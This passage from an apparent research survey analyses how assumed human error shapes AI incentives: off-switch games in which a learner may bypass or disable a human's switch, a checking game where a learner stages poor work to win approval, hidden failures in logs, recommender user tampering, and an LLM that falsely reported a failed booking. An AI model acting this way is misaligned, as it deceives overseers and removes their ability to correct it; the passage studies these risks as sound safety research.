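Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others. Their method estimates each annotator's weights separately and takes the median for each feature. An annotator whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. To allow for estimation error, the method chooses the policy with the best worst case across all sets of weights consistent with the data.

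The result is only approximately strategyproof. If each annotator compares *n* pairs and there are *d* features, the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), provided that the comparisons cover all the relevant behaviour. The loss compared with the best policy is at most on the order of

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

Adding annotators reduces the first term, because the median moves closer to the average, but increases the second term, because the method has to estimate more people's weights. To keep the second term constant with ten times as many annotators, each would have to compare a hundred times as many pairs.

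*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* examines a simpler strategyproof method called random dictatorship. For each question, the system picks one annotator at random and uses her answer. She can't gain by lying, because her answer matters only when the system picks her. The worst-case loss has no limit, since the method ignores how strongly people feel and can let a majority's weak preference override a minority's intense one. But when applied to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, the method loses only a limited fraction of the best possible value. The extreme disagreements behind the worst case did not occur in those data.

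Standard RLHF also gives annotators reasons to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes how, when annotators differ in ways the system does not record, RLHF implicitly combines their answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others voters rank below it. A voter in a Borda count can help her favourite by ranking its closest rival last.

Noise also gives annotators an opportunity to exaggerate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator with a β of 1 who values one response 1 unit above another picks it 73% of the time. If she picks it every time, her preference looks much stronger than it is. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that this opportunity disappears as annotators become perfectly consistent, provided that the training questions match those the system will face and that the system answers at random in proportion to its learned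 scores. Under those conditions, each choice an annotator makes counts as a single vote, and an annotator who already votes for her preferred response every time cannot exaggerate.

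## How assumed human error changes the incentive to defer or ask

A learner that is unsure what a person wants can either act on its best guess or ask her to decide. Asking makes sense only if she is likely to decide better than it would. Its model of her mistakes therefore affects both whether it asks and what it concludes from her answer.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reduce this choice to a single decision. A learner is considering an act worth U to a human. She knows U, but the learner has only a probability distribution over it. The learner can act at once, which earns both of them U, switch itself off, which earns 0, or announce the act and wait for her to permit it or press the off switch. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing her, including disabling the switch.

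If she permits the act with the Boltzmann probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), the learner's choices have these values:

- acting: E[U]
- stopping: 0
- deferring: E[U / (1 + exp(−βU))]

(The paper's own β is the inverse of the one used here, so a β of 0 there means a perfectly rational human.)

For example, the learner may believe that the act is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. Acting then earns 0.4 on average. If the human correctly permits a good act or stops a bad one with probability *q*, deferring earns 0.7*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*), or *q* − 0.3. The learner should therefore defer only if *q* is at least 0.7, which requires a β of at least ln(7/3), or about 0.85. At β = 0.5 the human is right 62% of the time and deferring earns 0.32, so the learner does better by ignoring her. At β = 2 she is right 88% of the time and deferring earns 0.58.

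The threshold of 0.7 is also how often the learner would be right if it simply acted. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the human has to be at least as accurate as the learner's own best guess:

| Learner's probability that the act is good | Value of acting | Accuracy the human needs | β she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
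| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Infinite |

The paper shows that a learner that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake, and the last row is an example. But deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the learner thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The learner gains from letting the human intervene only if it is uncertain about U and her decision depends on U. Without that uncertainty, it can only lose by letting her intervene. If she pressed the switch at random, the expected payoff from waiting would be a weighted average of the payoffs from acting and stopping, which can't exceed the higher of the two.

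For a learner whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from deferring over the best alternative:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that she permits the act, π′(U) is the slope of that curve, and a correction is any decision that overrides what the learner would have done alone. The term with |μ| is the expected loss if corrections came at random. The term with σ² is the benefit from corrections that depend on U, and it grows with the learner's uncertainty and with how steeply the probability of permission rises with the act's value. The paper's example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

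The Boltzmann rule fits the toddler badly, though, because it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and a toddler would not become more careful. Under the rule, if the act is worth +10 or −10 instead of +1 or −1, a human with a β of 0.5 is right 99% of the time, and the learner in the example should defer to her. If the designer assumes instead that her accuracy is always 62%, the learner should ignore her at any stakes. Both assumptions fit her behaviour in small decisions equally well, but they imply opposite policies for large ones.

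Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) considered the normal distribution and the softmax typically unrealistic, so *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error. They found that the learner's choice depends on only five statistics.

A designer can't secure deference just by making the learner very unsure. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the learner got the most reward when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its reward more when it had more acts to choose from. They also note that the human's decision is the learner's only source of information about U in this game. A learner with another source might disable the switch, find out what U is, and then decide for itself.

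### Deferring after learning from preferences

The off-switch game takes the learner's belief as given, whereas *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) derives it from feedback. The human first sends a message made up of comparisons, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. The learner uses these to estimate the value of every option and how uncertain each estimate is. It then carries out a new proposal, keeps the status quo, or defers to the human. If it defers, she compares the proposal with the status quo, with a normally distributed error in her judgement of each.

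Their lemma gives the expected payoff of all three choices. Let *d* be the proposal's estimated advantage over the status quo, *v*² the learner's variance for that advantage, and σ² the variance of the human's error on each option. With D² = *v*² + 2σ², the lemma simplifies to the condition that deferring is optimal when

(*v*²/D) φ(*d*/D) ≥ |*d*| Φ(−|*d*|/D)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. This is the condition Δ ≥ 0 from the off-switch game, with normal errors in place of softmax ones.

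If the learner expects the proposal to be better by 1, with a standard deviation of 1, it should defer as long as the human's noise, σ, is below about 0.62. At that level, the human would recognise a true advantage of 1 about 87% of the time. If the learner's standard deviation is 2, it should defer as long as σ is below about 2.35, a level at which the human would recognise the same advantage only 62% of the time.

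A learner that keeps only its best estimate has a *v* of 0, so it never defers to a human who makes errors. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, each with 30 noisy comparisons, the learner with point estimates never deferred, whereas three methods that tracked uncertainty led to similar decisions to one another. They conclude that designers should avoid models that produce only point predictions. A reward model that gives each chatbot response a single score is such a model, however accurate its scores.

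Asking also takes the person's time. In the example with +1 and −1, if asking subtracts *c* from the payoff, the required accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.7 + *c*. If *c* is above 0.3, even a human who is always right is not worth asking. For any positive *c*, a learner with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

### When the human cannot compare the options

The human may be unable to choose because the options are too close in value for her to tell apart. Benavoli and colleagues model this with a limit of discernment, also written σ. She chooses correctly when the values differ by more than σ and otherwise selects both. Deferring then has two values, one for the proposal and one for the status quo, each reduced by a small penalty ε for her indecision. A cautious learner defers only if the lower value is at least as good as acting or stopping, while a lenient one requires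 this only of the higher value.

In the example with +1 and −1, a human whose limit is below 1 always chooses correctly, and deferring earns 0.7. If her limit is 1 or more, she can never tell whether the act is good. Deferring is then worth 0.4 − ε under one rule and −ε under the other, so acting is better in both cases. The value of asking her therefore drops abruptly when her limit reaches 1, whereas under the Boltzmann rule it falls gradually as β decreases.

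The human may have values that conflict, for example if one medical treatment is safer and another is more effective. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that the usual annotation method makes people pick one of two responses even when they cannot compare them. She may then pick differently on different occasions, so she looks noisy to the learner although she has made no mistake. This gives the learner less reason to defer to her on the questions where her values conflict.

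One proposal is to let people answer that two options are incomparable, and to have the learner estimate several utility functions instead of one. This learner will probably defer to people more often, since several functions are harder to estimate than one.

The later paper also considers which proposal the learner should put to the human. A "corporate" strategy picks the one she is most likely to accept, while a "collaborative" strategy maximises her expected gain, given her errors. Suppose one proposal is certain to be 0.5 better than the status quo and another is equally likely to be 3 better or 1 worse. If the human knows the true values but her σ is 0.5, she accepts the safe proposal 76% of the time and the risky one 54% of the time, so the corporate strategy offers the safe one. However, she gains an average of only 0.38 when offered the safe proposal, compared with 1.46 for the risky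 one, because she usually rejects the risky proposal when it is bad. A designer who scored the learner by its acceptance rate would therefore reward the wrong choice.

### Consulting someone who is right with probability *p*

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds an adversary, such as someone attacking a computer network that an AI system defends. The defender can make one of two moves or ask a human, who knows the payoffs and has seen the adversary's move. The human picks the better reply with probability *p* and the worse one otherwise. The adversary doesn't know that the human is advising the defender.

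Their theorem has one condition for each move the defender could make alone. Let G be the expected gain from switching to the other move, counting only the cases where the other move is better. Let L be the expected loss from switching, counting only the cases where it is worse. The defender should ask if, for both moves,

*p*G > (1 − *p*)L

In the off-switch example, acting has a G of 0.3 and an L of 0.7, so *p* has to exceed 0.7, as before. If the human is always right, asking is worthwhile whenever there is real doubt about which move is better, but if she chooses at random, asking is never better than acting alone.

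When there is an adversary, the defender can benefit from asking even if it knows every payoff, because the human has seen the adversary's move. For example, if the right reply earns 1, the wrong one earns 0, and the defender expects the adversary's more likely move with probability 0.6, then acting alone earns 0.6 on average and asking earns *p*.

Agents do not always consult a more reliable human more often. Dable-Heath and colleagues also studied two agents that could each ask a human and were unsure which of two games they were playing. In one game, each agent had a best move regardless of what the other did. The other game was like rock-paper-scissors, where the best move depends on the opponent's. For some beliefs about which game it was, an agent became more likely to ask as the human became less reliable. This can happen because, in an equilibrium where agents choose randomly, each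 agent's probabilities depend on the other agent's payoffs. So a designer can't assume that training the human better will make a group of agents consult her more.

### How many options and how many confirmations

An AI system that expects mistakes can also change what it asks. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, analyse a robot that does not try to learn what a person wants. Its objective is to increase her power, measured by how many possible goals she could attain and how reliably. If C_g is the discounted probability that she attains goal *g*, her power is

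log₂ Σ_g C_gᶻ

where *z* (the paper's ζ) is greater than 1 and favours reliable success at fewer goals over unreliable success at many. They argue that 2 is a natural value for it.

In one problem, the robot offers her *k* options, each leading to a different outcome that she might want. A Boltzmann-rational human who values the outcome she wants at 1 and the others at 0 picks correctly with probability exp(β)/(exp(β) + *k* − 1). Another option gives her another attainable goal but makes her more likely to pick wrongly. Her power is greatest when

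*k* ≈ (exp(β) − 1)/(*z* − 1)

| β | Best number of options, with *z* = 2 | Chance that she picks the one she wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 73% |
| 2 | 6 | 60% |
| 3 | 19 | 53% |

Human error alone does not produce this limit. If *z* were 1, the robot would keep adding options, because each new goal would outweigh the extra mistakes. A reward learner would do the same if it considered many goals equally likely and maximised only the chance of satisfying the person. The numbers also depend on the Boltzmann formula being accurate for long menus, and its predictions were poor when Bobu and colleagues added near-duplicate routes.

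The robot can also ask for confirmation before it obeys an order. Here Heitzig and Potham assume that the human errs at a fixed rate ε whenever she gives or confirms an order. She wants either A or B. The robot obeys once she has given an order and confirmed it *k* − 1 times, and it starts again if she fails to confirm. Each step multiplies the value of success by γ. The discounted probability that she gets what she wants is

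γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

With γ at 0.99, this gives:

| Error rate | Obeys at once | One confirmation | Two confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| 10% | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.958 |
| 30% | 0.693 | 0.816 | 0.856 |
| 48% | 0.515 | 0.519 | 0.499 |

As the human becomes less reliable, the best number of confirmations rises from zero to two, then falls to one because a very unreliable human often fails to confirm an order she meant. Unlike the limit on options, this result also holds for a reward learner that gets a reward of 1 for doing what the human wants and 0 otherwise.

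The same robot usually lets the human pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently end its help. The analysis assumes that the human presses each button with a fixed probability, whatever the robot is doing. A press therefore gives no information about the robot's behavior, and the robot has no reason to treat it as a correction.

### Reading a request as evidence

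The human in these models doesn't consider why the learner is deferring. She is the literal human, H0, with different kinds of error. In Hadfield-Menell et al. and Benavoli et al., she compares the values of the options. Dable-Heath et al. fix her strategy in advance because they think people are unlikely to understand an AI system's model of the world. Heitzig and Potham let her adapt to the robot's past actions but not respond optimally to its policy, which she can't see. In the original off-switch game, a rational human loses nothing by ignoring the learner's reasons, because she already knows U.

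This changes when the learner knows something the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives a reward of 0.

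| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human's best response is to permit the code only on version 2.0, and the pair earns 1 on average. They earn 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and defers only about the newer code. So the assistant may not always defer, even to a perfectly rational human.

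Under this policy, the human can infer from a request that the code is for version 2.0. Her answer happens to be the same as before. But if the assistant asked only about the older code, she should permit the code on version 1.0 and refuse it on 2.0, the opposite of what she would do if she ignored what the request implies.

A change to the earlier example shows what the human can gain by reading the learner's deference as a sign of doubt. The act is still worth +1 or −1, but the human no longer knows which. The learner privately checks the act. Half the time, it then assigns a probability of 0.9 to the act being good, and otherwise it assigns 0.5. The human has a hunch that is right 65% of the time.

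If the human ignores why the learner is asking, she starts from the average probability of 0.7 that the act is good. Even when her hunch is against the act, she still puts that probability at 0.56, so she always permits the act and asking her achieves nothing. If she knows that the learner asks only when its own probability is 0.5, she follows her hunch, and the pair earns 0.15 on those occasions instead of 0. Reasoning about the learner makes her a more useful supervisor, even though her hunch is no more accurate.

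As in the block game, the players can also settle into an uninformative equilibrium. If the learner asks every time, the human learns nothing from a request and permits every act, and the learner gains nothing by asking less. The pair then earns 0.40 on average, compared with 0.475 when requests signal doubt.

The human can also read too much into a request. If the developers require the learner to ask every time, but she thinks it asks only when in doubt, she follows her hunch every time and the pair earns 0.35. They would earn more if she ignored the learner's reasons for asking and permitted everything.

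Giving the human better information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the file game with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant's best policy is to defer every time if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the best policy is to run one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

Garber and colleagues proved that the same reversal can occur with a human who ignores the assistant's choice. They compare her to a level-1 player because their level-0 player chooses at random. In this report's numbering, she is H0. They consider her a more realistic model of people, and her policy is much easier to compute than the best pair of policies. With such a human, extra information can lower the pair's payoff, which gives the assistant a reason to withhold it.

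## How the human's assumed depth changes the incentive to influence feedback

An assistant that withholds information from a person influences her decisions. In the assistance game, it gains by doing so only if its model predicts that the task will go better as a result. A system that earns reward from the feedback itself can also gain by making its work look better than it is. How much it gains depends on whether the human checks the work beyond how it appears, which depends partly on how far she reasons about the system.

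### Finding the incentive in a diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses this kind of gain with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, a square is a decision by the learner, a diamond is a reward it receives, and a circle is anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the learner knows when it decides.

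By their definition, a learner has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. In a diagram, this requires a path of arrows from a decision, through the event, to a reward. A system that learns its reward function from human judgements while it acts can have two kinds of path:

- learner's act → state of the world → reward
- learner's act → feedback → reward function → reward

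The designer wants the learner to use the first path. A learner that uses the second path gets a higher score without doing the task better. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering.

An arrow in a diagram shows only that an effect is possible. A rating could depend on how the work looks but hardly change with it in practice. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to influence the feedback, but it can't establish one. To find out whether influencing the feedback would benefit the agent, the designer also needs a model of how the human responds.

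The paper's running example is a grid in which an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent's reward function initially counts rocks instead, but visiting the user corrects this. The agent can also change the reward function. If it maximises the reward it observes, it makes both rocks and diamonds count and collects both.

One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. If the agent foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. But if it plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

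The assistance game, which ties the learner's payoff to the true reward θ, uses a different remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning. Every path from the feedback to the payoff then runs through the learner's own later decisions, so its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. Bayes' rule shows why. Averaged over the feedback *f* that the learner expects, its later belief equals its present one:

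Σ_f P(*f*) P(θ | *f*) = P(θ)

A learner that trusts its human model therefore can't expect to push its own belief in a chosen direction. This result assumes that feedback affects only the learner's beliefs and carries information only about the reward.

Even then, the learner might seek information in ways people would dislike, such as interrogating them. The remedy also depends on the human model, P(*f* | θ), which the designer has to specify because the learner never observes the true reward and so cannot learn the model from its own data. Everitt and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann rule, an obvious candidate, does not describe feedback that the learner has corrupted. A learner that applies the rule to such feedback may draw the wrong conclusion.

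Another option avoids specifying P(*f* | θ). The learner predicts which reward function the human would have taught it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then pursues that function. This works only if the learner can learn how people's feedback responds to its behaviour well enough to predict the feedback they would have given under that policy.

### Decision rules as nodes

An ordinary influence diagram shows what a player knows when she acts, but not how she came to adopt her decision rule, which gives the probability of each action in each situation she might face. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses a mechanised diagram to show this too. The diagram adds a node for each decision's rule and a node for the numbers that govern each other variable, such as the payoffs. Arrows into a decision rule show what the player takes into account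 when she adopts it.

A rationality relation lists the decision rules she might choose for each setting of the other rules and numbers, and it must list at least one. If she is perfectly rational, the list contains every rule that maximises her expected payoff. If she settles for something good enough, it contains every rule within some ε of the maximum. Hammond and colleagues mention this second case to show that the relations can represent bounded rationality. A set of rules that satisfies all the relations is a rational outcome of the game. When the players are perfectly rational and make one decision each, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria.

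The diagram includes an arrow into a decision rule only if changing the arrow's source, with everything else fixed, can change which rules are best. In one example, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm that sees only her education decides whether to hire her. Each side's best rule depends on the other's, so the arrows form a loop. But there is no arrow from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule, because once she knows whom the firm will hire, its reasons don't affect her best choice.

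The same test works for the models of the human in this report. Let π_H be the human's rule and π_R the learner's actual rule. The three formulas differ only in what determines the value of her option *c*:

- Boltzmann rationality: π_H(*c*) ∝ exp(β v(*c*))
- level-k: π_H(*c*) ∝ exp(β u(*c*, π̂_R))
- QRE: π_H(*c*) ∝ exp(β u(*c*, π_R))

In the level-k formula, π̂_R is the rule of an imagined learner one level below the human. In a cognitive hierarchy, it is a mixture of the rules of several imagined learners. The human calculates these rules from the learner's payoffs, so changing those payoffs can change her behaviour, even though changing the real learner's rule cannot.

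| Model of the human | Does her rule depend on the learner's actual rule? | Does it depend on the learner's payoffs? |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | No | No |
| Level-k from H2 up, and cognitive hierarchy | No | Yes, through the imagined learner |
| QRE | Yes | Only through the learner's actual rule |

In all three cases, if the learner responds to the human, its rule depends on hers. QRE is the only case in which her rule also depends on the learner's, and this circular dependence can have several solutions, as in the block game.

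The learner's incentive to influence feedback depends on whether the human's suspicion changes with how often the learner deceives her. A Boltzmann or level-k human does not become more suspicious when the learner starts to deceive her more often, so the learner can treat her as a fixed part of its environment. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), the human is more suspicious when deception is more frequent. Real people probably fall between these cases, because they can adjust to deception, but only if they eventually find out about it.

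### Level-k inside a diagram

*Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee and Wolpert, 2011) had already put level-k players into a diagram of this kind, called a semi network-form game. Machines and physical processes have fixed probabilities, while each person has a payoff function and one decision. Level-k reasoning supplies each person's decision rule, although the same diagram could use QRE or a cognitive hierarchy instead.

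Lee and Wolpert apply their model to an aircraft system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The system's designers assumed that a pilot would wait five seconds and then carry out the instruction exactly. According to a study of the Boston area that Lee and Wolpert cite, pilots did so in only 13% of cases. In 64% they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 23% they moved in the opposite direction. Lee and Wolpert instead model a pilot who combines the warning with what she sees, anticipates the other pilot, and weighs the danger against the disadvantages of a drastic manoeuvre. In this model, a pilot who expects false alarms may have good reason to ignore a warning. The designers' mistake is similar to building a reward learner with the wrong model of the human, although the warning system itself does not learn a reward.

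Their players also make mistakes differently from Boltzmann-rational ones. A player thinks of *M* possible moves at random, estimates the value of each from a limited number of simulated outcomes, and picks the one that looks best. If there are two options and her estimates are accurate, she misses the better one only when it never comes to mind, which happens half the time when *M* is 1 and one time in eight when *M* is 3. Raising the stakes does not reduce these mistakes, though it does reduce those of a Boltzmann-rational player.

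The later paper *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Wolpert and colleagues, 2012) extends the framework to repeated decisions. It states that a level-k player's strategy does not depend on what her opponents actually do. This independence makes the model much easier to compute, because the modeller can solve for one player at a time, with the others held at the level below. It also prevents the human from noticing a change in the learner.

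### A checking game

The following game is invented for illustration. A learner either does a job honestly or stages it, making poor work look good. The human either trusts the result or checks it. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice.

| | Human trusts | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Learner 0.6, human 1 | Learner 0.6, human 0.8 |
| Staged work | Learner 1, human −1 | Learner 0, human −0.2 |

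The learner's payoff is the approval it receives, so the players don't share a payoff, unlike in the assistance game. If the human checks with probability *c*, staging gives the learner 1 − *c* on average, which is 0.4 − *c* more than working honestly. If the learner stages with probability *s*, checking gives the human *s* − 0.2 more than trusting. The learner therefore does better by staging if the human checks less than 40% of the time, and the human does better by checking if the learner stages more than 20% of the time.

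A literal Boltzmann-rational human, who takes the work at face value, values trusting at 1 and checking at 0.8. She checks only by mistake, with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.2β)). A higher β means fewer mistakes, so more careful humans of this kind are easier to exploit. At β = 5 she checks 27% of the time, and the learner gains 0.13 by staging. If β is below about 2, she checks more than 40% of the time, and the learner no longer gains by staging.

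When level-k players make no mistakes, their choices alternate as depth increases. H0 trusts, so R1 stages. H2 expects R1 and checks, so R3 works honestly. H4 expects R3 and trusts, so R5 stages again. The incentive therefore reverses each time the human reasons two steps further, rather than falling steadily with depth. The order also depends on what H0 does. If H0 checked at random half the time, R1 would work honestly, H2 would trust, and R3 would stage.

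In the Nash equilibrium, both players are indifferent. The learner stages 20% of the time and the human checks 40% of the time. In a QRE where both have β = 5, the probabilities solve

*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(5(*c* − 0.4)))

*c* = 1 / (1 + exp(−5(*s* − 0.2)))

The only solution has about 28% staging and 59% checking. It is unique because staging falls as checking rises, while checking rises as staging rises.

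| Players | Human checks | Learner stages | Learner's gain from staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann human (β = 5), best response | 27% | Always | 0.13 |
| H0 and R1 | Never | Always | 0.40 |
| H2 and R3 | Always | Never | −0.60 |
| Nash equilibrium | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| QRE, β = 5 | 59% | 28% | −0.19 |

In the last row, the learner often influences feedback even though it has no incentive to. With 59% checking, staging earns 0.41 and honest work earns 0.6, so the learner stages only by mistake. If the learner made no mistakes and the human's β stayed at 5, staging would fall to 12%. An auditor who only counted staged jobs could not tell whether a learner was profiting from staging or making mistakes.

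When humans reason to different depths and the learner can't tell them apart, its best choice is to stage with everyone if fewer than 40% check and with no one if more than 40% do. Suppose that people who take two or more steps check and the rest trust. The learner is then just deterred if those people make up 44% of the population, the earlier all-purpose guess, but not if they make up 31%, the better-tested estimate. The alternation also largely disappears in a cognitive hierarchy. A human who reasons four steps expects a mixture of R1 and R3 learners, and she keeps checking as long as she expects more than a fifth of them to be R1.

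The payoffs determine whether the learner has any incentive to stage. If it received the human's payoff instead of her approval, staged work would give it at most −0.2 and honest work at least 0.8, so the learner would never gain by staging, however deeply the human reasoned. The payoffs also set the 40% and 20% thresholds, and the human's depth of reasoning determines which side of the 40% threshold she is on.

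### Choosing a remedy

The human model also affects which remedy looks best. A designer might halve the payoff the human loses by checking, so that checking yields 0.9 for honest work and −0.1 for staged work. Or the designer might give a learner caught staging a payoff of −1 instead of 0.

| | Original game | Checking costs half as much | Penalty for staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 20% staged, 40% checked | 10% staged, 40% checked | 20% staged, 20% checked |
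| QRE, β = 5 | 28% staged, 59% checked | 22% staged, 65% checked | 12% staged, 40% checked |
| Fixed mix of people | Honest if over 40% check | Honest if over 40% check | Honest if over 20% check |

In the Nash equilibrium, the penalty does not reduce staging, because the human checks less until the learner is indifferent again. In the QRE, the penalty works better than making checking easier. It also works well with a fixed mix of people, because a learner facing 31% checkers switches to honest work. Neither remedy changes how the level-k players behave. R1 still stages because H0 never checks, and R3 is still honest because H2 always checks. For annotators who do not know how the system is doing, the fixed mix seems the most realistic assumption, which favours the penalty.

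The human can do better still by committing in advance to check a random 41% of jobs. If the learner knows this, it does its work honestly, and her average payoff is about 0.92, compared with 0.6 in the Nash equilibrium. Without the commitment she would be tempted to stop checking, because checking honest work lowers her payoff by 0.2.

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, represent a commitment as fixing one player's decision rule in the mechanised diagram. The human's rule then no longer depends on the learner's, but the learner's can still depend on hers. They also stress that an intervention affects a player's strategy only if the player can see it before choosing. If a checking rate takes effect after training and the learner can't adapt to it, it may catch staged work but won't deter it. A commitment is useful to a developer because annotators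 check whichever jobs the random draw selects, so their depth doesn't matter.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Often the human can't check at any reasonable price. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a rater who sees only some of what a system did, such as a log of its work. She forms a belief about what happened and compares two results by the reward she expects each to have brought. If *o* and *o*′ are what she sees in the two cases and G is the true total reward, she prefers the first with probability

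1 / (1 + exp(−β(E[G | *o*] − E[G | *o*′])))

This human is Boltzmann-rational, and she judges behaviour by how good she believes it is. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it learns how good the behaviour looks to her.

Let J(π) be the true average reward of a policy π, and J_obs(π) the average reward she would estimate. Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which she overestimates, counting cases of underestimation as zero, and E⁻(π) the average amount by which she underestimates. By definition,

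J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Suppose that training finds a policy that is best by her estimate but not in truth. Compared with a policy that is best in truth but not by her estimate, it has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the left-hand side is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. Lang and colleagues call a higher E⁺ deceptive inflation, because the system gains by making her think too well of it. They call a lower E⁻ overjustification, because the system gives up real reward to make a good impression. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if what happened fully determines what she sees.

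Overjustification can look like good behaviour. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student spending all of a weekly one-hour meeting with a supervisor describing last week's work. This keeps the supervisor better informed than a fifteen-minute summary would, but leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

In one example, an assistant installs a program and can keep a failure out of the log. The rater sees a log that doesn't mention the program and assigns some probability to a hidden failure. If that probability is low, training favours hiding failures.

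A more suspicious rater does not always solve the problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the assistant had skipped the job. If the rater trusts a log with no message, the assistant learns to skip the installation, and if she distrusts it, the assistant learns to produce a long log she would rather not read. No level of trust leads to the ordinary installation she wants, because attempting it may leave an error message and skipping it never does. In simulations, the learned behaviour changed at the predicted level of trust in every case of the first example and in all but four cases of the second.

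The rater's consistency doesn't change these incentives, since even with β at infinity she would prefer whatever looked better to her. The incentives depend on her belief about the system's policy, which varies with her assumed depth. A literal rater takes the log at face value, while a higher-level rater interprets it as the work of an imagined system, which may be more or less deceptive than the real one. Lang and colleagues show that if she knew the real policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. A deceptive policy would then earn no more approval than it deserved. They describe this case as unrealistic. It requires the human's rule to depend on the learner's, as it does only in QRE, but without QRE's errors.

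A designer who knows what the rater believes can try to correct for it, but when two outcomes look identical to the rater, her feedback reveals only their average value, weighted by how likely she thought each was. Lang and colleagues tested four settings in which standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, one of them by luck. If the feedback is enough to determine the true values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. However, no one yet knows how to write down a real annotator's beliefs about a complicated task.

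### Learning from users

Systems that learn from their users, as recommender systems do, can also influence what those users want. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, draw the path as

recommendation → user's later preferences → later clicks → reward

Changing a user's preferences differs from tampering with the reward function, which in this model is a fixed count of clicks or likes. The user is part of the environment, and the system changes how the user responds. Most of the remedies from Everitt and colleagues don't apply here because they assume that the protected quantity has no effect on what happens next, whereas a user's preferences affect every later click.

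Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between having such an incentive and acting on it. A system exploits user tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect preferences. In their simulation, a standard learning algorithm made 30 recommendations to each of five kinds of user. With all but the politically centrist user, it gave up some early clicks to shift the user's preferences and get more clicks later. They built the possibility of polarisation into the simulated users, so the result shows that an algorithm can find such an opportunity but not how common these opportunities are. None of the four models of the human covers this case, because each treats what she wants as fixed.

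The most direct evidence for chatbots comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers repeatedly trained a safety-trained model with eight billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. The model almost always behaved well at first, except in some conversations about risky decisions. Within a few rounds of training, it had learned harmful ways to earn approval, such as falsely reporting that a failed booking had succeeded. Similar problems appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

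The simulated user in the booking task resembles H0 in the checking game. She could not see that the booking had failed, so she rated what the assistant told her. Ratings based on what happened later might have removed much of the incentive to influence her feedback, but the reward in training depended only on the short conversation.

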